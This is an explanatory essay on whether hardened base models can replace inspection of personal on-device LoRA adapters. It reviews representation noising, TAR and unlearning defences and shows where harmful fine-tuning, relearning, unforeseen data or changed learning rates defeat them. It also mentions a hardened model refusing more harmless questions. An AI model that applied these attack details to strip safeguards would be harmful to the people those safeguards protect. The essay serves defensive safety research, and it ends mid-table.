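# Whether tamper-resistant base models can substitute for inspecting personal adapters

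## Personal adapters, and two ways to keep them safe

A personal adapter is a small set of extra weights that adapts a shared language model to one user. Weights are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. A model that fits on a phone has a few billion weights, normally the same for every user. An adapter leaves those unchanged and adds a few million more, trained on one person's messages, reviews or notes. The model can then draft replies in that person's style or guess what they will like. Since the data are private, the obvious place to train the adapter is the user's own device, where the company behind the shared model sees neither the data nor the adapter.

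Developers also train their models to refuse certain requests, and later training can undo this, sometimes unintentionally. One response is to inspect adapters before or during use. Another is to leave them uninspected and build the shared model (the base model) so that no adapter can easily remove its safeguards. Researchers have proposed several ways to achieve this property, called tamper resistance, but it is much less clear whether it works well enough to make inspection unnecessary.

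### Refusal training and its undoing

A developer first trains a language model to predict text, then shapes how it behaves. Refusal training is the part of this second stage that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Developers typically use two methods for it, according to *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024). In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on requests paired with the answers it should give. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, training rewards the kinds of answers people prefer.

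Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller and narrower set of examples. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, measures how improbable the desired answers are under the model (the loss), and shifts the weights slightly to lower the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the shift. This procedure treats refusals like any other learned behavior. Training on examples that pair harmful questions with obliging answers, known as harmful fine-tuning, will therefore remove them, and Qi and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which a few steps were enough. Harmless data can also weaken refusals, an unintended effect called benign drift.

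### What an adapter is made of

Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so a thousand customised models need a thousand complete copies. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed storing only a compact correction. LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation, and it is now the usual form of adapter. Take one weight matrix W with d rows and k columns. LoRA replaces it with

W' = W + (α/r) · BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α is a constant that scales the correction. The number r is the rank, and it is small. Training adjusts A and B and never touches W. B starts out as all zeros, so at the first step the adapter changes nothing and the model behaves exactly like its base.

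An adapter saves space because A and B are thin. A 4096 by 4096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 16, B and A together have 16 × (4096 + 4096) = 131,072 entries, which is 1/128 as many. An adapter that covers two such matrices in each of a model's 32 layers has 64 pairs and about 8.4 million weights, which take up 17 MB at 16 bits per weight. A model with those dimensions typically has about seven billion weights, which take up 14 GB. For GPT-3, a much larger model, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each customised version from 350 GB to 35 MB. A hundred versions then needed about 354 GB in total, including the base model, instead of 35 TB.

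The correction is also detachable. A program can add BA into W for speed, then subtract it later to recover W and add somebody else's. An adapter is therefore a separate file that people can copy, test or delete, which is part of what makes inspection possible.

Evidence on LoRA's capacity suggests that a small adapter file can do a lot of damage. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that adapters learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, and fell behind only when the data exceeded what the adapter could hold. Even at rank 1, an adapter over all the matrices of an eight-billion-weight model has about 3 million adjustable numbers, and one person's history of a few hundred records is tiny by that standard. So a low rank doesn't make an adapter safe, and an adapter's size reveals very little about how far it has moved the model's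 behaviour.

### Who trains adapters today

Most adapters in commercial products are not personal. Some come from the company that made the base model. Google (2025) says it decides after evaluation whether to train LoRA adapters for particular features of Gemini Nano, its model for Android phones. Microsoft (2025) adapted Phi Silica, the small model built into its Copilot+ PCs, for its own Learning Zone app. In these cases the company holds the data, the adapter and the base model, so it can test any of them.

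App developers train another group of adapters. The clearest current case is Phi Silica. Microsoft's *LoRA Fine-Tuning for Phi Silica* describes how a developer collects a few thousand example conversations, runs a training job of about 45 to 60 minutes through a subscription to Microsoft's cloud, then downloads the adapter and loads it in a Windows app, where it runs locally. Microsoft says the training data are not available to it, even though the training happens on its cloud. It warns that a tuned model may pick up stereotypes from its data, lose general ability or repeat private records word for word, and it asks customers to monitor and audit what the model produces, which leaves the duty to inspect with the app developer.

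Apple had a similar arrangement and has dropped it. With Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* toolkit, developers trained adapters of about 160 MB on their own machines and hosted them on a server, from which each user's device downloaded the right version. Developers needed Apple's permission to ship an adapter but not to train one, and Apple told them to evaluate it for safety themselves. The last release of the toolkit does not work with version 27 of Apple's operating systems. In *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, someone who appears to be Apple staff wrote, "we're no longer supporting adapters as of OS 27". Apple's *Foundation Models updates* for June 2026 let apps use any language model through the same framework, including models that run on the device. An app that uses another model bypasses any hardening that Apple might have built into its own.

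Hosted fine-tuning, in which customers send their data to the provider and use the tuned model over the internet, lets a provider see more than any other arrangement. It is also becoming less available. OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations on May 7, 2026. An email quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on the company's developer forum, gives January 6, 2027 as the last day for new training jobs. Customers' existing tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

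An app developer's adapter is one file for all of the app's users, so someone can test it once, before release. Personal adapters are different for each user, and each may change whenever the phone retrains it. They are still mostly confined to research. As Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026) point out in *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, phones ship with the same weights for everyone, and the model adjusts to its user only through the records that the software puts in its prompt.

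The same paper removes most of the doubt about whether a phone can train a personal adapter. Geyko and colleagues used an iPhone 17 Pro to train rank-8 adapters for a model of three billion weights on individual users' product reviews, so that the model could predict each user's ratings. Training on a history of 405 reviews used about half a battery charge, while a history of 987 drained the battery before training finished. In a separate test on movie tags, where the median history had only 36 records, training took a median of three minutes. Adapters trained on the phone improved personalisation scores as much as those trained on a server, and the user's history never had to leave the device.

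In their procedure, a server first trains a "task adapter" on data from many users and merges it into the base model, so that the model can do the task. The phone then trains the per-user adapter on top. A hardened base model would have to keep its protection through both rounds of training, unless the developer hardened it after the merge. The protection would also have to survive the compression to 4 bits per weight that lets the model fit in the phone's memory.

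In *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*, Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google, replace training on the phone with a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. Their hypernetwork reads examples of a user's writing and produces a LoRA adapter in a single pass, entirely on the device. The developer trains the hypernetwork beforehand, and every adapter it produces is a mixture of building blocks learned during that training. In principle, this lets the developer study the range of possible adapters without seeing any user's actual one, which ordinary training on the phone does not allow.

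Users can also train adapters without the phone maker's cooperation. Tether's *An Edge-First Generalized LLM LoRA Fine-Tuning Framework for Heterogeneous GPUs* presents software for doing this on consumer devices, and privacy is one of its stated aims.

### Hardening, inspection and what it takes to substitute

A developer hardens a base model once, before release, by altering its training so that later fine-tuning has trouble removing the safeguards. The main attraction is that the protection travels with the weights. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences by when they act. Unlike defences built into the base model, those that adjust the fine-tuning itself or repair a model afterwards need somebody in charge of the fine-tuning. A phone maker that supplies the training software is better placed to take on that role than a company that publishes its weights for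 anyone to download, because it could build checks into the software. But the phone maker loses this advantage as soon as a user trains with other tools.

Inspection means any check of a particular adapter, and it takes three forms. An inspector can read the weights, looking for patterns in A and B that are associated with lost safeguards. The inspector can also attach the adapter to the base model and test how the combination behaves, for instance by sending it harmful requests and counting the refusals. The third form is reviewing the training data, before or after training. The three forms affect privacy differently. Reading the weights requires the adapter file, testing requires a working copy of the adapted model, and reviewing the data requires the records that on-device training was meant to keep private. A check by a program that runs on the user's own phone and sends nothing back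 still counts as inspection, because the result depends on looking at that adapter.

Hardening can substitute for inspection only if it protects people at least as well when nobody looks at any adapter. The fair comparison is with inspection as someone would really carry it out, including its misses. If a realistic check caught 60 of every 100 dangerous adapters, hardening would have to stop at least 60, and the ones it let through could be no worse than the ones the check missed. It would also have to deal with anything else the check would have caught. For example, an adapter could refuse every harmful request and still have memorised its user's passwords. Someone who rejects hardening as a substitute can still think it worth having as one layer among several, which is a much easier claim to defend.

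### Accidents and attacks

Whether a safeguard is good enough depends on what it has to withstand. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes safety from security. Work on safety has mostly dealt with accidents, which are fairly stable once identified, so analysts can estimate how often they happen. Work on security assumes an adversary who looks for the weakest point and changes methods when one fails, so past frequencies are a poor guide and analysts have to consider the worst case.

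Suppose ten million people each train an adapter, and one ordinary training run in a million happens to destroy the model's refusals. A company might reasonably accept the ten faulty adapters that result. But an attacker who knows which data cause the failure can produce it every time, so the base model's low average failure rate gives no protection in the worst case.

In their later study of durability, Qi and colleagues apply this to fine-tuning. Average-case safety concerns the ordinary user who removes safeguards by accident. Worst-case security requires that no adversary can remove them, at least within stated limits. They compare this with the certification of burglar-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A claim about a hardened model needs similar limits, specifying which changes to the weights and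 how much training it covers.

Qi and colleagues argue in the earlier paper that a safeguard which fails against deliberate attack may still prevent a good deal of accidental harm, and that its failure against attackers should not count against it as protection from accidents. If personal adapters go wrong only by accident, then a hardened base model that experts can break might still be adequate. But the line between accident and attack is blurred. A user who trains an adapter on a folder of violent fiction out of curiosity, for example, falls somewhere in between. The attacker also need not be the user, since anyone who can send a person email can put text into a history that the phone may later train on.

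### Four conditions for a hardened model

In *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, Rosati and colleagues (2024) set out what a successful defence must achieve. They assume an attacker with enough training budget to fine-tune a model but not to build one from scratch. They call a model "immunized" if it meets four conditions.

The first condition is resistance. Let f be a score for how harmful a model's answers are, and let φ be the highest score the defender will accept. Let M* be the hardened model, and M*(t) the same model after t steps of harmful fine-tuning. Resistance is strong if f(M*(t)) ≤ φ for every t. It is weak if the score stays within φ only for a limited number of steps, which the defender tries to push beyond the attacker's budget. The paper suggests setting φ to the score of the original safety-trained model before any attack. It also mentions a laxer test, in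 which the hardened model only has to be less harmful than an undefended one after the same attack, but does not count passing this test as an actual defence.

We can't judge whether ordinary use would overcome weak resistance by directly comparing step counts from different experiments, because the number of examples per step varies. The phone runs of Geyko and colleagues made three passes over each history, one record at a time, so 405 records took 1,215 steps. Several of the fine-tuning attacks that Qi and colleagues describe in the durability study use 64 examples per step, so 1,000 steps process 64,000 examples.

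Stability requires the hardened model to do about as well as the original on harmless tasks before anyone fine-tunes it. It should also be no easier to trick with prompts than the original.

A defence has to generalize from the harmful examples it was built with to others, because the defender will not have the attacker's data. For in-domain generalization, the defender's and attacker's examples are the same kind of material, such as toxic text. For cross-domain generalization, the defender might harden the model against toxic text and then face an attack that uses harmful questions and answers. Rosati and colleagues leave open how much cross-domain generalization anyone can realistically expect.

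The last condition is trainability, which means that on harmless data the hardened model should improve about as much as the original does, in nearly the same number of steps. The paper calls this condition optional, since a model that cannot learn anything still resists attack, but adds that without it people would feel strong pressure to undo the defence for innocent reasons. The condition can hardly be optional for personal adapters, because a base model that no data could change would be useless for personalisation. The paper recommends testing trainability on tasks that a model does badly until it trains on them, such as turning text into structured data. This test is rather coarse for personal adapters. Learning one person's tone or taste from a few hundred records is subtler, and a model that passes the test could still do it poorly.

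The framework covers only supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning or direct editing of the weights. It also assumes that the model was safe to begin with.

### The measures

Experiments on hardening mostly use four measures, two of behaviour and two of knowledge. BeaverTails is a dataset of harmful questions in 14 categories, such as animal abuse and violent crime. A classifier trained on it scores a model's answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). In *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024), an ordinary chat model scored 0.05 before harmful fine-tuning and 0.72 to 0.74 after training on 10,000 harmful examples. StrongREJECT also runs from 0 to 1, but it accounts for how specific and convincing an answer is as well as whether the model complied.

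WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber weapons. A hardened model should score no better than 25 percent, the score expected from guessing among four options. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on general academic subjects, and a good score shows that the model has kept its ordinary abilities. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

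Harm scores should be read alongside ability scores. Hossain and colleagues search for the most damaging attack on a model, but consider only attacks that lower its MMLU-Pro score by at most 10 percent. Without that limit, they got some models that scored as very harmful on StrongREJECT but may have been too damaged to help anyone do harm.

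## The case for hardening: representation noising

One argument for hardening is that refusal training teaches a model not to use a harmful ability but leaves the ability in place. A few steps of harmful fine-tuning can then bring the behavior back, because the attacker has little left to teach. If the developer instead removed the underlying information, the attacker would have to teach it again, which should take much more data and computing.

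In 2024, Rosati and colleagues turned this argument into a training method called representation noising (RepNoise). Later tests overturned much of their result. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report that RepNoise and the other earlier defences they tried failed once they varied the attacker's learning rate. The reasoning has held up better than the method, though, and several groups have since tried to remove harmful information more thoroughly.

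Rosati and colleagues designed RepNoise for a defender who can't intervene once the attacker has the model. A developer whose model trains privately on millions of phones is in much the same position, and RepNoise needs no access to any user's weights or data.

### Evidence that the ability survives

A model's activations are the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a text, and together they make up its internal representation of that text. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace RepNoise to findings about how little refusal training changes inside a model. One is that fine-tuning often adds only a thin "wrapper" around existing abilities, and that removing the wrapper restores the old behaviour. Another is that refusal depends on a single direction in the activations. Erasing that direction stops the model from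 refusing, while adding it makes the model refuse even harmless requests.

Rosati and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from a model's activations whether a text is harmful. The probe did no better on a model after harmful fine-tuning than before it, which suggests that the attack used information already in the model. They also tested the usual safety training by teaching a chat model to refuse another 10,000 unsafe questions. This gave no protection. After the weakest attack in their main tests, the model scored 0.75 on the BeaverTails harm scale, compared with 0.47 for a model without the extra training.

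### The three-part loss

RepNoise needs pairs of examples: a harmful question with a harmful answer, and the same question with a safe answer, usually a refusal. Training then minimises

L = stability + α · noise − β · ascent

where α and β are constants that set the weight of two of the terms.

The stability term is the ordinary prediction loss on the safe answers, and it keeps the model fluent and well behaved. The ascent term is the prediction loss on the harmful answers. Because of the minus sign, training raises this loss, so the model gets worse at predicting harmful text. A prediction loss has no upper limit, so Rosati and colleagues take its logarithm to keep it from outweighing the other terms.

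The noise term works on the model's activations instead of its output. At each step, the program collects the activations on the harmful answers and draws a set of random numbers from a Gaussian distribution. Training then shrinks the distance between the two sets. Both the noise and ascent terms skip the words shared by the two halves of a pair, mainly the question, so the model can still interpret the question and decline to answer. Without this mask, the defence failed against the strongest attack in the main tests.

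The paper's main text uses β to weight the ascent term, but its algorithm uses β to weight the noise term, so it isn't entirely clear which term had a weight of 1 in the main model and which had 0.001.

### Why ascent is not enough

Making harmful answers improbable sounds like removing them, and the explanation of why it isn't rests on mutual information. The mutual information between two quantities measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

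I(X; Z) = H(X) − H(X | Z)

Here X is the input text, Z is the model's activations, H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X | Z) is the uncertainty that remains once Z is known. If the activations contain no information about the text, the mutual information I(X; Z) is zero. A model computes its output Y from Z alone, so Y can't contain any information about X that Z has lost, and therefore I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; Z).

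Gradient ascent weakens the link between the activations and the harmful output, but the activations can still hold information about the harmful text. A little fine-tuning then teaches the model to use that information again. The noise term is meant to remove it. If every harmful text produced activations from the same random distribution, those activations would give later layers no information about the text.

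The implementation falls short of this ideal because it compares a batch of activations with a batch of noise, which checks only that the activations look random as a group. Each text could still produce its own distinctive pattern, just as the output of a good cipher looks random but still carries the message.

When Rosati and colleagues trained a model with only the stability and ascent terms, the weights changed most in the last layers, and harmful text became improbable mainly there. RepNoise therefore applies both the ascent and noise terms at every layer. The program computes the ascent term by attaching the model's output stage to each layer in turn and measuring how well that layer alone predicts the harmful answer.

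The representation noising paper tested whether the defence depends on how deeply it changes the model by freezing some of the 32 layers while hardening the rest. The defence failed completely with the first ten layers frozen, but freezing the last dozen made almost no difference. Oddly, freezing only the final layer let one of the larger attacks through, which may just reflect how erratic the method is.

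Noise without ascent also fails. It left the model easier to corrupt than an undefended one, and the noised model scored 0.77 after the weakest attack.

### What the theorem shows

Rosati and colleagues support the method with a theorem. It uses an existing formula for the probability that training will take a model from its starting weights θ₀ to weights θ* that perform well on a new task, in this case a harmful one. The probability is the product of two factors, one that depends on the difference in loss between θ₀ and θ* and one that depends on the gradients (the slopes of the loss) along the paths between them. According to the theorem, this probability is lowest when the starting weights minimise I(X; Z) on the harmful data.

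The proof relies on heavy simplification. It leaves out the randomness of training and sets to zero a term that the paper acknowledges might play a major role. It also assumes that a higher loss goes with larger gradients, which isn't true in general. The proof seems to contain a sign error as well. Its first factor, exp(−[L(θ*) − L(θ₀)]), where L is the loss on the harmful data, gets larger as the starting loss rises, but the proof requires it to get smaller.

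Even with the sign fixed, the theorem would only rank starting points. It doesn't give the number of steps an attacker needs or show that training with the RepNoise loss gets close to the minimum. In their 2026 paper, Rosati and colleagues write that no existing method of this kind has theoretical guarantees. They propose a method that provably slows training instead of removing information, then prove that an attacker who understands it can restore the original speed by making the model larger.

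### The original results

The main experiment used Llama-2-7B-chat, a Meta model with seven billion weights. Rosati and colleagues hardened it with one pass over 10,000 pairs from BeaverTails. They then ran six attacks, training it on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples at each of three learning rates, and scored the harmfulness of its answers to questions it had not trained on. After 10,000 examples at the highest rate, the hardened model scored 0.12 and the undefended one 0.73. The hardened model scored no higher than 0.13 in any of the six attacks.

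| Defence | Before attack | Weakest attack (1,000 examples, lowest rate) | Strongest attack (10,000 examples, highest rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| More refusal training | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Vaccine (milder setting) | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| Ascent only | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| Ascent and stability | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| Security Vectors | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

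Vaccine trains a model to tolerate shifts in its activations. Security Vectors, the only other defense that performed nearly as well as representation noising, attaches a ready-made harmful adapter during the attacker's training so that the model has little left to learn. Security Vectors works only if the defender controls the fine-tuning.

The comparison favours RepNoise because the defender trained on the same examples that the attacker used, but this overlap made little difference. When Rosati and colleagues gave the defender and the attacker separate sets of 5,000 examples, the hardened model scored 0.10 at the highest learning rate and the undefended one scored 0.74. They also withheld five kinds of harm from the defence, including violence and crime, and attacked with those. The hardened model scored at most 0.14, while the undefended one scored at least 0.74 at the same learning rate.

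In a second set of tests, the attacker trained each model to continue toxic prompts with toxic text, making four passes over only 351 examples. At the highest learning rate, the hardened model scored 0.07 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.71 for the undefended model.

Hardening changed no standard benchmark score by more than 0.02, but it made the model less likely to fully answer harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as a request for the definition of a bomb. The share of full answers to these questions fell from 88 to 71 percent. This would affect every user of a phone assistant, including the great majority whose adapters would never have caused trouble.

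RepNoise also worked on a 13-billion-weight Llama model and four smaller Qwen models, with no score above 0.12. Some of the very low scores came from models whose output had broken down altogether, so those scores are better evidence of damage than of selective removal.

### The limits its authors concede

The protection was fairly limited. An attack with 10,000 examples at nearly four times the highest learning rate in the main tests raised the score to 0.74. At the original highest rate, a second pass over the 10,000 examples could also overcome the protection.

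The method was also erratic. Rosati and colleagues tried three random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of a training run. After the strongest attack, the hardened model scored 0.11 with one seed, but with the other two it scored 0.75 and 0.77, which meant the defence had failed. (The paper's text calls one of these failing seeds quite robust, which contradicts its table.) Doubling the defence's learning rate ruined it, as did running it for two passes instead of one. A developer could still test many versions and release the best, but if a version is chosen for beating a known set of attacks, that success is weak evidence that it will resist the next one.

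The most serious limit for personal adapters is that the defence can fail on kinds of data the defender did not foresee. The withheld categories all came from BeaverTails, so they shared its style and sources. Hardening on BeaverTails gave almost no protection against the strongest toxic-text attack, and against the weakest the hardened model scored 0.63, worse than the undefended model's 0.40. When Rosati and colleagues attacked with 100 examples built from HEx-PHI, a separate set of harmful questions, the score was 0.74. Adding 230 HEx-PHI examples to the defence lowered it to 0.01. The gap is easy to close once the developer knows about it, but a developer who never sees the adapters or their data has few ways of finding it.

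### Whether the information is really gone

The paper's probe results fit poorly with its theory that RepNoise works by removing information about harmful text. The version that produced the headline results resisted attack, yet a linear probe detected harmful text in it almost as accurately as in the original model. Accuracy fell by an average of only 0.003, which could easily be chance. The main text reports a significant drop, but that result comes from an earlier version with a different weight setting. In a separate comparison of settings, the earlier one gave poor protection, with a score of 0.65 after the strongest attack, even though it had removed more information.

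A probe is a crude test because it shows whether harmful text can be detected from the model's activations, not whether they contain the information the model would need to write it. Still, where RepNoise worked, it may have done so by moving the model's weights to a point from which certain kinds of training go badly, rather than by removing harmful information.

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) object more broadly in *CTRAP* that selective removal leaves a model's general ability to learn intact, so an attacker can use that ability to teach it the harmful behaviour again. In their test, RepNoise slowed the attack at first but had lost its advantage after about 400 steps.

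This objection seems stronger for safeguards against typical harmful questions than for those that remove specific facts. To answer a typical harmful question, a model mostly needs general knowledge and a willingness to help, and no developer can remove those. But if a specific fact about a pathogen has really been removed, the model won't necessarily be able to work it out, and an ordinary person's messages are very unlikely to contain it.

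### Successors

Much of the later work has focused on removing such facts, which is called unlearning. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, attribute earlier failures to training that disrupted more than the target fact. When they made a model unlearn that the capital of France is Paris, its memory of Spain's capital weakened 84 percent as much. The training had damaged representations that many facts share, such as the idea of a capital. An attacker's data will activate those shared representations even if it doesn't contain the missing fact, so fine-tuning repairs them and the fact returns.

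To fix this, they find the directions along which activations vary most from text to text, which tend to be the shared ones, and remove them before computing each change to the weights. What remains is more specific to the target. This reduced post-attack accuracy on hazardous facts about biology and computer security more than 30 times as much as the best earlier method they tried.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, put numbers on the same idea. Relearning often reversed more than 90 percent of the change along the dominant directions, and much less along minor ones. In their analysis, the share recovered after T steps is roughly

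1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where σ² is the variance of the activations along a direction and c is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance therefore takes a hundred times as many steps to recover. Adding their technique to Sondej and Yang's cut accuracy on questions about cyberattacks after relearning from 37.2 to 31.6 percent, where the original model scored 57.6. Without Sondej and Yang's step it helped much less, leaving accuracy above 50 percent.

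Other researchers have replaced harmful representations with something other than noise. Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, use paired examples, as RepNoise does, but push the activations on toxic text towards those on its harmless counterpart. They report better resistance to relearning than earlier methods, on models of at most about two billion weights. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) describes a method that still worked after five passes of relearning, while most of the methods it was compared with failed after one.

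*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) reports the widest tests so far, applying a refined version of the 2025 method to three models and five kinds of content. The content included both knowledge and habits, such as flattering the user or giving abusive answers. After ten passes over a few hundred relearning examples, the remaining reduction in the probability of unwanted answers was 4 to 40 times as large as with the best of five other methods, which did not include RepNoise. An attacker who knew how the method worked did no better than one who didn't.

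Those ratios can make a small effect look large, because the rival methods sometimes achieved almost nothing. For answers about animal abuse, the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) fell by only about 13 percent. Sondej and colleagues point out that these reductions compound, so a 50-token answer keeps about a thousandth of its original probability. But that figure applies to one exact wording, and a model can give a harmful answer in many other ways. Refusing harmful requests is also more a habit than a piece of knowledge. Removal has therefore made the most progress on dangerous knowledge, and much less on the refusals that a personal adapter could weaken.

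## The case for hardening: training against simulated attacks

Representation noising changes a model's activations in a way that is meant to make harmful fine-tuning fail. A more direct approach is to simulate fine-tuning attacks while hardening the model, check whether the safeguards survive, and adjust the weights until they do. Developers can't simulate every attack, so this works only if the model also resists attacks it wasn't trained against.

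Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, trained a very small language model against simulated attacks. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, extended the approach to a modern chat model with a method called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). In their tests, TAR was much better at keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model than at preserving its refusals. Since personal adapters mostly threaten refusals, TAR's weaker results on refusals are more relevant here.

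### Training for what happens after training

Ordinary training looks for weights that have a low loss now. Meta-learning looks for weights that will have a low loss after some further training, usually so that a model can pick up new tasks quickly. With a single step of further training, it minimises

Σᵢ Lᵢ(θ − η∇Lᵢ(θ))

where θ stands for the weights, Lᵢ is the loss on task i, ∇Lᵢ(θ) is the gradient of that loss and η is the learning rate. The expression in the outer brackets is the set of weights after one step of training on task i. The procedure has two loops, one inside the other. The inner loop fine-tunes a copy of the model on a task. The outer loop measures how well the copy did, then changes the original weights so that the next copy will do better.

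Henderson and colleagues reversed the goal for tasks that a developer wants to block. In their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), the inner loop fine-tunes a copy of the model on the harmful task, and the outer loop changes the original weights so that the copy does worse. Ordinary training on a desired task runs alongside to keep the model useful. Ideally, harmless training from the resulting weights proceeds normally, while harmful training gets stuck at a poor solution.

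They called such models self-destructing, but they used the term more loosely than later papers do. The model doesn't have to lose its general ability. It only has to be such a bad starting point for the harmful task that an attacker might as well begin with random weights. Henderson and colleagues measure the attacker's remaining advantage as

max M(f(θ, D)) − max M(f(θʳ, D))

where D is the attacker's dataset, f is a way of fine-tuning, M is the resulting performance on the harmful task and θʳ is a set of random weights. Each maximum is over all the fine-tuning procedures the attacker can afford to try. Blocking has succeeded when the difference is zero or less.

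Their experiment used BERT-tiny and a collection of professional biographies. The desired task was identifying a person's profession, and the blocked task was identifying their gender. They replaced the pronouns with "they" because otherwise even a model with random weights learned to identify gender from ten examples. The simulated attacker could try 50 combinations of settings. The blocked model did about as well at identifying gender as one with random weights, however much data the attacker had. An older method, which removes gender information without simulating any fine-tuning, gave no protection.

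Simulating 16 steps of an attack was enough, although the real attacks ran for up to 1,000, which suggests that training against short attacks can protect against much longer ones. But the method had trained the model on the desired task, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model could still learn other tasks, as a personal adapter would require. Henderson and colleagues also left attacks that use adapters to future work.

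### TAR's two loops

Tamirisa and colleagues worked with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta chat model with eight billion weights. TAR starts from an ordinary safeguard, which doesn't have to resist tampering. For refusals, this is the model's existing refusal training. For dangerous knowledge, it is a preliminary stage of training that pushes the activations for each token of hazardous text towards a random vector assigned to that token. This stage alone cut the model's accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions from 70.5 to 27.3 percent, but fine-tuning attacks brought it back to 61.6 percent on average.

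The main stage then repeats the following round 750 times for dangerous knowledge, or 100 times for refusals:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on harmful data for 64 steps.
2. Measure how safe the copy is on data that the simulated attack did not use.
3. Work out which change to the original weights would have made the attacked copy safer, and which would protect the original model's general ability.
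4. Apply both changes to the original weights and discard the copy.

As a formula, TAR minimises

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

where E is an average over simulated attacks and L_TR, the tamper-resistance loss, is low when the attacked copy is safe. The retain term L_retain adds two quantities. One is the ordinary prediction loss on harmless text. The other is the squared distance between the model's activations on that text and those it had at the start of the main stage. The two λ constants set the balance. Raising λ_TR from 1 to 4 lowered biosecurity accuracy after attack from 39.9 to 35.2 percent, but it also lowered accuracy on general academic questions from 62.5 to 54.7 percent.

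Step 3 requires knowing how the copy's loss depends on the original weights. Calculating this exactly would mean tracing the effect of a tiny change in those weights through all 64 steps of training, which isn't practical for a model this size. Tamirisa and colleagues instead use the straight-through approximation. They write the attacked weights as θ + Δ, where Δ is the total shift the attack causes, and treat Δ as fixed. Suppose an attack moves one weight from 2.0 to 2.7. They assume that if it had started at 2.1, it would have ended at 2.8. They can then calculate the slope of the loss at 2.7 and use it to adjust the original weight of 2.0. This is inexact because a different starting point would also have changed the attack.

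They also measure the loss at intervals during each simulated attack, so a single run of 64 steps also serves as a set of shorter attacks. In a comparison of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, longer simulations gave longer protection, so a developer can increase resistance by using more computing power.

### Why entropy worked better than cross-entropy

Henderson and colleagues hardened their model by maximising the attacker's loss. For a language model, this is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried maximising it, the attacker's loss became very high at the start of the simulated attack, then fell within a few steps and stayed low.

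One likely reason is that a model can have a very high cross-entropy by being confidently wrong, and it may need to retain a lot of information about the right answer to avoid it so reliably. Henderson and colleagues had met an extreme case with only two possible answers, where a model can maximise the loss by swapping the labels and an attacker can simply swap them back. To deal with this, they let the simulated attacker rescale the model's outputs optimally before they measured the loss.

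For dangerous knowledge, TAR maximises entropy instead. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over all possible next tokens, regardless of which one is correct. It is highest when all tokens are equally likely. Llama 3 has 128,256 tokens, so each would then have a loss of ln(128,256), or about 11.76. To reduce the loss, the attacker has to concentrate probability on the correct tokens, which lowers the entropy. If the entropy stays high throughout the attack, the loss can't fall very far.

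In one attack, Tamirisa and colleagues trained a TAR model for 1,000 steps, and the loss never fell below 7. The same attack on a model hardened with an earlier unlearning method took fewer than 20 steps to reach a loss at which the hazardous knowledge returned. But TAR's protection became less predictable after about 500 steps, when just changing the order of the training data could affect the outcome.

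Maximising entropy doesn't suit refusals, because a model with near-maximal entropy produces gibberish instead of declining politely. TAR therefore trains refusals with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a loss that falls as the model favours one answer more strongly over another. The simulated attack trains a copy of the model to give harmful answers, and the outer loop adjusts the original weights so that the copy still favours refusing after the attack.

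### Results on dangerous knowledge

The table gives accuracy in percent, taken from the current version of the paper, which corrects errors in the first release. "General knowledge" is accuracy on MMLU, excluding the subjects closest to the hazardous one. The last column averages over 500-step attacks, 26 for biosecurity and 24 for each of the other subjects.

| Subject | General knowledge, undefended | General knowledge, TAR | Hazardous knowledge, undefended | Hazardous knowledge, TAR before attack | Hazardous knowledge, TAR after attack |
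|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 67.3 | 54.7 | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemical security | 68.2 | 56.5 | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
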